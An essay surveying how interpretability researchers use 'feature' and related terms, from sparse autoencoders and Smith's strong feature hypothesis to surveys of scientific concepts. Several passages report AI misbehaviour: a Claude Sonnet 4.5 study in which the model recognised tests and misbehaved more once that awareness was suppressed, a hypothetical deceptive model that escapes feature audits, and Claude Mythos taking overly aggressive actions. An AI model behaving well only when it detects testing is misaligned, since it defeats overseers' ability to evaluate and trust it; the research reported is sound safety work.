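The same notes discuss the features that autoencoders miss. The largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops in the city. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found. This inference assumes that the model has a feature for each coffee shop it knows about. Olah compared the rarest features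 to dark matter, because researchers might never be able to observe them directly.

Templeton and colleagues, who trained that autoencoder, presented their method as the natural one to try "if one believes these hypotheses", and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents captured the model's computation. Their abstract uses "feature" in two senses. The autoencoders' "up to 34 million features" are latents, but the statement that the "suite of features is incomplete" makes sense only if the model has features of its own, which the latents may or may not match.

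### One world with its own categories

Natural-abstraction theory starts with the world a model learns about. Its best-known proponent, John Wentworth, thinks the world makes some categories more useful than others, so different minds that study the same world should arrive at roughly the same ones. On this view, a trained network is largely a learned picture of the world, and its features, if it has any, are its internal representations of those categories.

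*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that an advanced AI system would keep its knowledge of the world in a separate module, made up of smaller modules that share a format and represent concepts people would recognise. If so, researchers might be able to interpret all of that knowledge at once.

In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), an AI safety podcast, Wentworth discussed the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists might describe the cell as making inferences and pursuing goals, but their models of it are huge systems of interacting quantities. Wentworth compared these models to the inside of a neural network, because the cell seems to act like an agent but the agent is hard to find in the equations. Olah and colleagues had borrowed the idea of circuit motifs from research on the same bacterium, whereas Wentworth concluded from it that a detailed model of a system's parts can leave the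 system's purpose unclear.

Natural-abstraction theory resembles the universality claim in *Zoom In*, but it is stronger. Universality would be true if vision networks reliably formed the same curve detectors, even if those detectors reflected only how people build and train such networks. For natural-abstraction theory to be true, the shared categories must also come from the world. It would be hard to defend if capable models with different designs consistently learned incompatible categories from the same data.

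One critic complained on a forum that Wentworth's work was hard to connect to anything real. The critic had expected a search for natural abstractions to find concepts such as "truth-telling" or "Arabic" in language models, as other interpretability work had. Instead, Wentworth's results were about random variables and causal diagrams, and didn't identify any abstractions in GPT-2 or LLaMA. In Marconi's terms, theorists could reason with the word "abstraction" but had trouble pointing to an example in a network. Researchers who use autoencoders, by contrast, can point to thousands of latents but disagree about what follows from calling one a "feature".

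Some of the disagreement between these camps is about facts. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that researchers should keep studying whatever their explanation of a model leaves out until the explanation recovers 99% of the model's performance. An interpretability researcher replied that existing methods can reach 99% only by including a large part of the model, and guessed that the obstacle was real messiness in the network, which better methods wouldn't remove. The first participant expected better methods to overcome it, because current ones are primitive. Both understood the 99% standard the same way, and a method that met it with a small explanation would settle the matter.

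### Mechanisms, populations and stages of training

Researchers working on *parameter decomposition* look for a model's units in its weights. They try to find simple mechanisms first and then infer features from them. This order suits the imaginary model with directions for both animals and attributes. On this view, a pattern in the activations that no mechanism uses as input isn't a feature of the model, even if it is easy to describe. The programme would fail if a network's weights couldn't be split into parts much simpler than the whole.

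*Representation engineering* starts with patterns across whole populations of neurons. Its proponents borrow two labels from neuroscience. The *Sherringtonian* view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thought through individual neurons and the connections between them. The *Hopfieldian* view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through the activity of populations. Representation engineers favour the Hopfieldian view, so they study representations before neurons and circuits.

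The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the basic technique with a network of three neurons. A researcher gives the network many texts about cats, averages its activations, and gets perhaps (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is the "cat direction". Activations that point roughly the same way suggest that the network is processing something about cats.

The researcher chooses the concept in advance, so this technique can't show which concepts are basic to the network. The network may also represent cats as pets and cats as metaphors in different directions, and the average then mixes the two. Someone who thinks networks consist of sparse features will see the average as a crude measurement of one or more of those features. A representation engineer can treat it as a useful summary of the population's activity without claiming that the network is built from such directions.

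*Developmental interpretability* draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a network's structure changes during training. According to *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of the 2025 *Shallow Review*, its researchers build tools to detect and interpret abrupt shifts called phase transitions. The review's description of this work uses none of the four words. The Alignment Research Center, a theory group, wants formal explanations of networks' behaviour that a computer could use even if no person could follow them, so these explanations wouldn't need features that people can name.

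### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024, Lewis Smith argued in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that much work with sparse autoencoders relied on a view of models that few researchers had stated openly. Smith worked on autoencoders at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. To avoid the ambiguity of "feature", he called a direction an "atom".

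Smith separated two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which he thought was well supported, is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong version is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Smith called the strong version, combined with the assumption that people can interpret every direction on its own, the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

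The hypothesis matters for safety because some researchers had proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous, a plan known as *enumerative safety*. Smith doubted that a complete list would be possible, for several reasons:

- Concepts have no obvious smallest unit. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a network might represent "greyhound" separately or as a variation on "dog".
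- A larger catalogue can be a worse explanation. As with the reggs and rubes, an autoencoder with latents to spare may list combinations instead of the colours and shapes that make them up.
- Some variables have meaning only inside a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.
- A direction's role can vary. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that helped the model track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The texts that activated these latents most strongly suggested that they had narrower meanings.

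The most far-reaching objection came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the idea that a system must contain an explicit representation of everything it knows. If we explain how a chess player chooses moves by saying that she has a picture of the board in her mind, we still have to explain how she chooses a move on the imagined board, which is nearly the same problem. At some point, part of the system must behave in the right way without consulting another representation. Dennett called this sort of knowledge *tacit*.

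Smith's example was AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers move A to move B because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be nothing in the program that represents the reason. Similarly, a bacterium pursues survival and reproduction through many separate behaviours, without representing those goals anywhere. If a language model were deceptive without representing its deception, researchers could check every feature on a list and still miss it.

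The AlphaZero example shows that a system can work like this, not that language models do. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He also accepted that finding explicit representations can reveal particular dangers, but he objected to treating a catalogue as a guarantee that there are no other dangers.

In the comments, one reader doubted that any experiment could distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people can't understand. Smith replied that researchers could look for a structure that clearly does a job in the network but can't usefully be broken down into one-dimensional directions, such as the circles that represent weekdays. He treated these circles as evidence against a hypothesis about one-dimensional features, whereas Olah had already reformulated the hypothesis to include them.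 Smith warned that people could keep rescuing the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

The best reply to Smith is that the linear picture led to a risky prediction that came true. Elhage and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect sparse features in superposition, which implied that something like a sparse autoencoder should find interesting structure in language models. It did, and Smith called this "genuinely quite great science". Another reader gave a reason to expect directions. If a network treats some cases differently from others, there is a boundary between them and a direction at right angles to that boundary.

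This is a good defence of the weak hypothesis, which Smith already accepted. It doesn't show that everything in a network is a feature, which enumerative safety requires. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He also thought far fewer researchers held it by then, though he doubted his essay was the main reason.

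### Three explanations of the same error

Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and how large the error seems depends on how researchers report it. Suppose a language model has a loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) of 2. The loss rises to 13 if researchers set a whole layer's activations to zero, and to 3 if they replace them with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has "recovered" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. But raising a good model's loss from 2 to 3 makes it much less capable.

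One researcher therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model that performed as poorly as the model with the autoencoder inserted. For the best published result he knew of, an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, it was about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He guessed that for most autoencoders it was between a hundredth and a tenth of the original model's training computation, or less.

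Olah's dark matter could explain part of the error, because an autoencoder can't reconstruct features it hasn't learned. If Smith is right, some of what is missing may not be features at all. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition might say that the autoencoder uses a single dictionary to describe activations when different circuits use different ones.

A large error is not decisive evidence against any of these views. It would be better evidence if each camp predicted how the error should change as dictionaries grow. Smith thought the strong hypothesis implied a definite set of features that good autoencoders should converge on, perhaps with a visible change in the results once a dictionary was large enough. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

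### An argument about guessing the ontology

The forum dialogue *why not just train for interpretability*, apparently by Wentworth, is about whether researchers can design networks that are easy to understand from the start. A character named Simplicio proposes a network shaped like a decision tree. The narrator replies that researchers had already combined many such trees into random forests and found the forests nearly as hard to interpret as today's networks. The narrator says the problem is that "the real world has a preferred ontology" and Simplicio is guessing at it, like someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city and then tries to fix it by adjusting the drawing.

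A more sophisticated character suggests sparsity. The narrator agrees that sparsity is common in the world, but objects that we still wouldn't know which quantities should be sparse, or which mathematical penalty would produce the right kind of sparsity. If the design is wrong, the network will look like a mess, and the researcher will learn that the guess was wrong but almost nothing about how to improve it.

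A researcher who had worked on weight-sparse transformers took this as a veiled criticism of that work. The author replied that the dialogue had been a draft for a long time. The researcher argued that autoencoders already provided evidence against the narrator's view. Autoencoders rely on one crude guess, that the true ontology is sparsely active. This guess isn't enough to determine the ontology, but the resulting features "seem closer to the true ontology than the neurons are". If a guess had to be almost entirely right to be useful, autoencoders should have found only "random sparse garbage". Making connections sparse as well had simplified circuits that previously involved a huge number of latents. The researcher concluded that anyone who believes in natural abstractions should at least try adding such constraints one at a time.

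Both sides assume there is a true ontology and think sparsity is related to it. They disagree most clearly about research strategy, and this disagreement depends on the factual question of whether researchers can learn from a partly correct guess how to make a better one.

The evidence on this is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders located the region of their planted features, more than the single piece of information the narrator expected, but didn't find the right units. Heap and colleagues' results for random networks weaken the researcher's argument, because they show that finding something other than garbage doesn't bring a method closer to the network's own ontology. The small circuits in weight-sparse models are better evidence, because researchers tested them by removing parts.

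The phrase "true ontology" is also ambiguous. The narrator repeatedly writes of the real world "or a net trained on it", as if the two had the same ontology. The researcher moves from the "true ontology" to the "true features", and another commenter wrote about the "native ontology" of neural networks. The world's ontology and the network's may differ. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, calculates with months by ordinary addition instead of moving around the calendar. An autoencoder that found the features the model uses for this would be closer to the network's ontology than to the calendar's.

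Another commenter suggested testing whether a design matches the true ontology by checking whether it helps training. A constraint that fits should make the model both clearer and more capable, because it steers the network towards what it would otherwise have to discover. The weight-sparse models do badly on this test, since they need far more computation than ordinary ones. The researcher replied that estimates of the extra computation were pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to be efficient, and doubted that even a complete understanding of a GPT model would reveal how to train one with much less computation. The two therefore disagreed about whether poor performance would be evidence against a proposed ontology.

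The experience of one commenter, a biologist, supports parts of both positions. The commenter had spent months adjusting a DNA language model to make its neurons easier to interpret, and many of them became so. The commenter had hoped to find one neuron for each of two 22-letter patterns, CRP and FNR, but the model used groups of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. It handled CRP well but "didn't have use for a single direction" covering the whole pattern.

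The commenter learned more by comparing the model's activations with one another, which didn't require assuming which units to look for, and took this as support for the dialogue. But the months of trial and error had also partly worked, as the sparse-circuits researcher would have predicted.

The participants in this exchange agreed on standard cases but drew different inferences from them, and they didn't fully agree on what would count as a counterexample. They seemed to agree on what "true ontology" meant but didn't, and nobody asked whether it referred to the world or the network.

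### An argument about whether superposition is real

Researchers noticed a misunderstanding in a discussion of how interpretability research relates to Wentworth's ideas. One interpretability researcher said that autoencoders already do what Wentworth wants, because only a few latents matter for any given input. Another participant called them nearly the opposite of what Wentworth wants. This participant took a *low-dimensional summary* of a layer to mean a fixed list of variables, shorter than the list of neurons, that is sufficient for every input. An autoencoder makes the list longer, even though most of its entries are zero for any given input.

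The researcher added that any full description of a model would be large because of superposition. The other participant thought superposition was "basically not real and a confused concept", and doubted that the description had to be so large, since engineers can often compress a model by simplifying its tables of weights. The researcher thought this compression works *because of* superposition, and said the two must be talking past each other.

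The researcher then gave an example. If an autoencoder has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half of those latents are interpretable, the layer seems to contain eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. Isn't that clear evidence of superposition?

The sceptic answered with an imaginary model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties like size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal using only those numbers. An autoencoder trained on these later layers might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers don't use the category "giraffe". Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, they would draw a unicorn, even if the model had never seen one.

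The researcher counted interpretable directions as features, and so took the many animal latents as evidence of superposition. The sceptic counted only the variables the model computes with, and the drawing layers have fifty of those. Under the sceptic's definition, a drawing layer with more than fifty dimensions would have no superposition, whatever the autoencoder found. The two could agree about every activation, weight and latent and still disagree about whether the layer has superposition.

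Another participant accepted the example but thought language models were different. The drawing model always does the same thing, whereas a language model does many things that rarely occur together. A separate set of variables for each would waste space on impossible combinations, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb. Reusing the same dimensions for different tasks would be more efficient. The features within each task could then combine freely, while the tasks themselves were in superposition. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary might even learn fifty latents for animal properties rather than a thousand for individual animals, because it also needs room for every other task.

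This reply made the disagreement easier to investigate, because researchers could test whether a model reuses the same directions for tasks that seldom occur together, and whether the parts of the model that perform each task read different variables from those directions. The participants had at first seemed to agree about "low-dimensional summary" and "superposition", but within a few messages they had identified a difference between their views.

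### Judging features by what they are good for

Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn made questions of this kind less urgent for its interpretability team. When the team asked whether its new approach was "really mech interp", it answered no and added that "semantics are unimportant here". That remark was about the name of the field, but the team's standards also affect the word "feature", because under them researchers can use a direction without deciding whether it is one of the network's basic parts.

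The team's main example was an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoder latents did no better, despite the effort that had gone into autoencoders, and Nanda emphasised the simpler method's success in his talk on the change.

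An ambitious reverse engineer might ask whether this direction was one feature or a mixture of several. The DeepMind team was content with a partial understanding because it was enough to repair the test. Pragmatists can set aside what a feature ultimately is, but they still have to know what a direction represents. This repair depended on the direction representing awareness of being tested. If subtracting it had made the model generally less careful, misbehaviour might have increased for that reason instead. The team acknowledged this problem and called for checks that such an intervention has the intended effect.

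The team studied autoencoders hoping they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. After six months of improving the trade-off between sparsity and error, it felt it had learned little about whether this was possible. It learned more from practical tests. For example, its prediction that classifiers built on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for finding unexpected things, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a person.

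Some readers who commented on the Alignment Forum announcement objected to the strategy, but hardly at all to the terminology. One saw the strategy as part of a wider retreat from trying to understand intelligence, and another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A reader who welcomed the change quoted Kuhn's remark that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that researchers recognise as acute. This gives practical tests a scientific role too, because a theory of features that repeatedly led to better tools would have some claim to be true.

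All the camps would probably agree that a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and affects what the model writes about it is a good candidate for a feature. They differ on two less typical cases. In one, a probe can read a property from a layer, but nothing later in the network uses it. In the other, the network relies on a counter that matches nothing in its input. The answers below are inferences from each camp's general position.

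| Picture of a model | Is the readable but unused property a feature? | Is the internal counter a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger sparse network | Probably not, because a larger network would have no reason to give it a neuron | Doubtful, because it is not obviously a property of the input |
| Reflection of the world's categories | Possibly, if it is one of those categories | No, because it belongs to a procedure |
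| Set of mechanisms in the weights | No, because no mechanism reads it | Yes |
| Activity of populations of neurons | Yes for monitoring, but not for control | Only if someone thinks to look for it |
| System to make safer by any useful means | Yes, if detecting it helps | Yes, if changing it helps |

### New words in 2026

By 2026, some researchers were defining "feature" in ways that avoid choosing between these pictures. Barez and colleagues remain agnostic about the mathematical form of features and treat current methods as approximations shaped by those methods' assumptions. They also warn that a structure researchers have found and can manipulate may be only one of many ways the model represents the same concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* finds that the objects researchers call features are alike only in being internal units that someone can intervene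 on. Galison's account predicts this kind of thin meaning, because researchers can carry out the same intervention while disagreeing about what they have intervened on.

Other authors kept the older meaning. Naseem, in the same year, still defined features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* still called latents features, but found that the automatic labels of many didn't match their behaviour. It also noted that Anthropic had become more cautious about such labels in its later work on steering.

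Much of the field already worked without the four words. *White-box safety* sorts interpretability research from 2025 under 14 headings and describes each one. "Circuits" appears in one description, "features" and "polysemantic" in another, and "superposition" in none. The two headings with these descriptions cover 77 of about 200 listed papers. The other descriptions refer to concepts, directions, activations, variables or phase transitions. The descriptions are brief, so the papers themselves may well use the missing words.

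Some newer terms name a direction after the method that finds it. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, which measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect how likely the model is to produce a given word, such as "France". Averaging over about a thousand prompts gives a direction that pushes the model towards saying the word. The blog calls the space of such directions *J-space* and notes that the "France" direction isn't quite a feature for France, because a model can process information about the country without being likely to name it.

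In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. "France" became active in J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "China", Claude answered with the yuan. Yet J-space typically contains only 6 to 7% of the variation in the direction that represents a concept. Someone who defines features by their effects on a model's output might call that small part the feature, while someone who defines them by what activates them would probably count the whole direction.

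Anthropic also still uses autoencoders. In tests of Claude Mythos, it found latents for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model took overly aggressive actions. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had been using them to detect risky actions and refrain from them. A label such as "security risk" described the inputs well enough but poorly predicted the effect of suppressing the latent.

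*Activation verbalizers* are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary English, without a list of features. A *natural language autoencoder* also turns the description back into activations, so that researchers can check how much information the description kept. The interpreting model can't explain how it arrives at its descriptions, and some of them are guesses. The descriptions also consist of common words, and Marti and colleagues found that people understand such words in different ways.

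## Joint work and surveys: does the language work between groups?

People who understand a word differently can still work together if the work doesn't depend on the difference. The comments published beneath *Toy Models of Superposition* are a good place to look for this. Elhage and colleagues invited responses from researchers with whom they had discussed their early results. Some worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and others at Redwood Research and Conjecture, two organisations that work on AI safety. One was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and another at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is best known for mathematical theories of agents.

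### Replications of the toy models

Many of the commenters had repeated the experiments with their own code, which they wrote from the description in an early draft before Elhage and colleagues released theirs.

| Commenters | What they repeated | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | The basic demonstration, the conditions under which superposition begins, and a plot of the geometry | Some activation functions produce more polysemanticity than others |
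| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | The basic demonstration and the conditions under which superposition begins | An exact solution for two features in one dimension |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | The basic demonstration, the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, and sudden jumps during training | Nothing further |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Some of the main graphs | Plots for very small models, which fitted the same picture |
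| Adam Jermyn (independent), Evan Hubinger (MIRI) and Nicholas Schiefer (Anthropic) | Several results | A way to train toy models to be monosemantic |
| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | The basic demonstration and the experiments on individual neurons | Nothing further; his results were identical |

McGrath's solution corrected the original account. Elhage and colleagues had described models that either give their single dimension to one feature or store both features in opposite directions. McGrath left out the bias, calculated the average error for every pair of weights, and found a third arrangement. If both features are important and often active, both can have a weight of about 1/√2. The model then stores (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and reconstructs each feature as the average of the two.

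This can reduce the error. Suppose both features are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The averaging model's squared errors then add up to 1/12 on average. Without a bias, a model that stores only one feature has an average error of 1/3, as does one that uses weights of 1 and −1. McGrath called the new arrangement the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised it could occur with uncorrelated features.

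Fred Zhang, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained why the fractions of a dimension that features occupy add up to the number of dimensions when the features pack efficiently. The paper had only observed this. In the pentagon, for example, five features occupy 2/5 of a dimension each, which makes 2. Zhang recognised that these fractions are related to the *leverage score*, which measures how much one row of a matrix contributes to the space that all the rows span. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which is 2 for the pentagon. If the directions are evenly spread, each feature's leverage score equals its fraction of a dimension, so the fractions also add up to the rank.

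The vocabulary and the equations were therefore good enough together for people in different organisations to reproduce and correct one another's results and prove things about them. But the commenters did not all use "feature" in the same sense. Elhage and colleagues used it for one of the numbers in the toy model's input, and Zhang used it for the vector that represents that number. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture also used it for what a sparse autoencoder learns. Nobody was confused, because each input number in a toy model has exactly one direction, and anyone can check whether what the autoencoder learned matches it.

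In a trained model, nobody supplies those pairs. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could study toy models because "we do know what the features are". The commenters never had to agree on how to recognise a feature, so their success is only weak evidence that they would have agreed.

Conjecture's researchers tested autoencoders on artificial data, which they made from features they had chosen, and on a small language model. On the artificial data, their autoencoder learned almost exactly the chosen features. They also found signs that they could count the features, for instance by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The results on the language model were inconclusive. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders were too small or undertrained, but they had no list of true features to check this against. They expected the method to recover the features of real networks "inasmuch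 as they have them".

The commenters were also a friendly sample, since they already knew the work and had chosen to spend time on it. They didn't necessarily represent the research camps associated with their employers, either. Hubinger worked at MIRI, but his contribution was an experiment on small networks, written with one of the original paper's authors, so it doesn't show that MIRI's theorists would have used the words the same way.

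### A prediction about a trained model

Neel Nanda's comment describes a case in which researchers had to find the features. Other researchers, including Martin Wattenberg, an author of the toy-models paper, had trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in Othello. From its activations, a probe with a hidden layer could classify each square as empty, black or white. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different position, the model output moves that were legal in the new position. So the model seemed to compute and use the state of the board, but linear probes couldn't recover it. This looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

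Olah suggested that the model might have linear features of a different kind. Nanda had the same idea independently, and found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. To see why a linear probe for colour then fails, let colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, let turn be +1 when black is to move and −1 otherwise, and let ownership be +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't. Colour equals ownership multiplied by turn, and no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A linear probe can read ownership, and Nanda got the model to play legal moves on the altered board by editing its activations along the probe's directions.

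This is better evidence of a shared language than the replications, because Olah and Nanda separately drew the same inference from the hypothesis before Nanda's experiment confirmed it. Nanda thought the hypothesis had faced a real risk of being refuted. The risk was limited, though, because if ownership had failed too, a supporter could have proposed another set of features. Researchers can also work out from Othello's rules what a good player must keep track of, but ordinary text has no such rulebook.

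### A review with 29 authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) surveyed the state of research on trained models. Its 29 authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire, several universities and other organisations. Sharkey, Wu, McGrath and Nanda had commented on *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Wattenberg had helped to write. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet work on developmental interpretability, and Lucius Bushnaq works on parameter decomposition. The authors therefore included people with quite different pictures of what a model is.

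Being listed as co-authors of the paper is weak evidence that the researchers agree. According to a notice at the front, Apollo Research combined their perspectives on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the paper doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution.

Some of the wording is broad enough for different camps to endorse. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". Ambitious reverse engineers can aim for prediction, while pragmatists can aim for the other practical goals. The definition probably fits Star and Griesemer's concept of a boundary object.

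Sharkey and colleagues treat "feature" more carefully in the review. In a footnote, they adopt "latent" for the elements of a learned dictionary, citing Smith. They also list the "absence of clarity around the nature of features" among the most significant open questions. They know that the meaning of "feature" is unsettled and have agreed on wording that avoids the problem.

They are less careful with "superposition". In the main text, the superposition hypothesis is that networks are *capable* of representing more features than they have dimensions, but in a diagram caption it is that models *do* represent many more "concepts" than they have dimensions. The toy models established the first claim for small networks. The sceptic in the argument about drawing animals rejected the second, and a person could accept either claim without the other.

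The authors seem to have agreed more about the limitations of sparse autoencoders and related methods. They list eight, including large errors, a failure to describe the network's mechanisms, and the frequent lack of a latent for a concept that researchers need. For example, autoencoders trained on a model's pretraining data generally have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data do.

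Sharkey and colleagues offer several possible reasons for missing latents. The model may not represent the concept the way researchers do, the autoencoder's training data may be too narrow, or its dictionary may be too small. The autoencoder may be working properly if the first explanation is right, but it has missed something if either of the others is. People who disagree about the explanation can still agree that the missing latent needs explaining, much as Lorentz and Einstein agreed that measurements of fast electrons mattered.

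Sharkey and colleagues also report broad agreement that decomposing networks correctly into "atomic units" is a central problem. This agreement may be shallower than it sounds, because someone who thinks several decompositions are equally good could accept that the problem is central while expecting no single solution.

### Shared tools for tracing circuits

Laboratories have also worked together on attribution graphs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode had written a joint post about circuit tracing and cross-layer transcoders. The post covered extensions of the research, perspectives on it and future directions. Lin also pointed readers to open-source transcoders and circuit-tracing software.

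Tools like these let people coordinate with very little agreement about meaning. Two laboratories that load the same transcoder have the same numbered latents, so one can tell the other to look at latent 4,012 and both will examine the same thing, whatever they think a feature is. The number works like the specimen labels in Grinnell's museum.

Researchers could test how much the words contribute by repeating the exercise without the shared file. One team would describe a feature of a trained model in words, including the inputs that activate it and its effects on the output. Other teams would search the same model using their own methods, and all the teams would then compare the directions they found. If the directions were nearly the same, the description would have been enough to identify the feature. If the directions differed but all fit the description, the first team would have chosen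 one of several possible meanings of "feature" without saying so.

### A documentary study of "mechanistic"

Joint projects show that a language can work, but people whose misunderstandings stop them from working together don't publish joint papers. To learn how researchers use a word more generally, someone has to study usage directly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, did this for the first word of "mechanistic interpretability", tracing it through papers, forum posts and tweets. They found four uses:

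- Research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
- Any research that describes a network's internals.
- Any research from a particular community, which grew up largely around concerns about AI safety.
- All research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research on images highlighted the pixels that had influenced a network's output. He used "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from that work. The circuits researchers then turned to language models, where another community had been studying neurons, attention and probes for years. That community wasn't highlighting pixels either, so the original distinction no longer applied, but the circuits researchers kept the name. In a popular 2022 guide, for instance, Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as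 mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the shared label hid a division and led people to duplicate work. Members of the older community complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. The older community had learned that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2025, based on an experiment with autoencoders on random networks.

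This method can show that several meanings exist and how they arose, but not how common each one is. Saphra and Wiegreffe chose which texts to discuss, and they were participants in the dispute because both had published in the older tradition.

In an appendix, Saphra and Wiegreffe mention "feature" as another overloaded term. Some researchers use it for the concepts that sparse autoencoders find, but its older and wider meaning is any vector that represents data, whether people design it or a network learns it. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard this as an ordinary ambiguity, the kind researchers usually resolve by talking in shared venues. They consider "mechanistic" different because it also marks membership of a group. If some people use "circuit" or "superposition" partly to show which group they belong to, comparing definitions will not capture that use.

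As part of a documentary study of "feature", two readers could take a random sample of papers from each year and independently mark whether each use of the word means an input variable, an input property, a represented direction or a latent. The passages they disagreed on would deserve as much attention as the totals for each meaning, because other readers may misread the same passages.

### Surveys of "representation" and "gene"

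Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave scientists cases and looked at how they applied the word "representation", rather than asking them for definitions. They thought that reviewing how even one discipline uses the word would take too much work.

The survey recruited people through emails to researchers and online advertisements, and 736 completed it. The analysis covered the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about experiments that recorded the brain's response to pictures, usually of faces, and rated six descriptions on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions treated the response as standing for something: it represents the face, is about the face, or identifies it. Two were causal: the brain responds to the face, or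 processes it. The sixth was that the response carries information about the face.

In three of the four studies, Favela and Machery gave two randomly chosen groups different versions of the case. Each study has a close counterpart in the disputes about features.

| Case | Effect on whether participants said "represents" | Counterpart for "feature" |
|---|---|---|
| The response comes from one neuron or from a whole brain area | Almost none | A single neuron or a direction across many |
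| The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists | A monosemantic or a polysemantic latent |
| The area's activity merely goes with faces, or the area also feeds into a larger network | None found | A direction that later layers ignore or use |
| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresents the house | A dog latent that is active for a fur coat |

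An overwhelming majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular response represented a face, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to say that the brain responds to the face or processes it. The disciplines differed only slightly. Most individual answers were also near the middle, rather than split between two opposing groups.

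The groups used the word in much the same way, but their members were unsure how to apply it, which is neither false agreement nor a known difference. The same could be true of "feature". Many definitions of "feature" depend on "represents", so any vagueness in "represents" carries over to them.

Favela and Machery tentatively concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists might need to reform or abandon it. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) called their conclusion premature and questioned their assumption about the role of concepts in science. A concept may be useful in research without sorting every case into "representation" or "not representation". Richmond took them to be arguing that "representation" has no legitimate place in brain science, a stronger claim than theirs, since they stayed neutral between reform and elimination. But the objection also applies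 to "feature", because researchers who hesitate over a strange case may still use the word productively in ordinary ones. A middle rating is also hard to interpret, since a participant may be unsure what the word means or may just want to know more about the experiment.

Philosophers and historians have argued that biologists in different fields think of genes differently, and that this affects how they do research and how outsiders understand it. Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, tested such claims with a questionnaire for biological scientists at the University of Sydney. The results tentatively supported some of the proposed differences, but the study couldn't show how widespread they were because all the participants came from one university.

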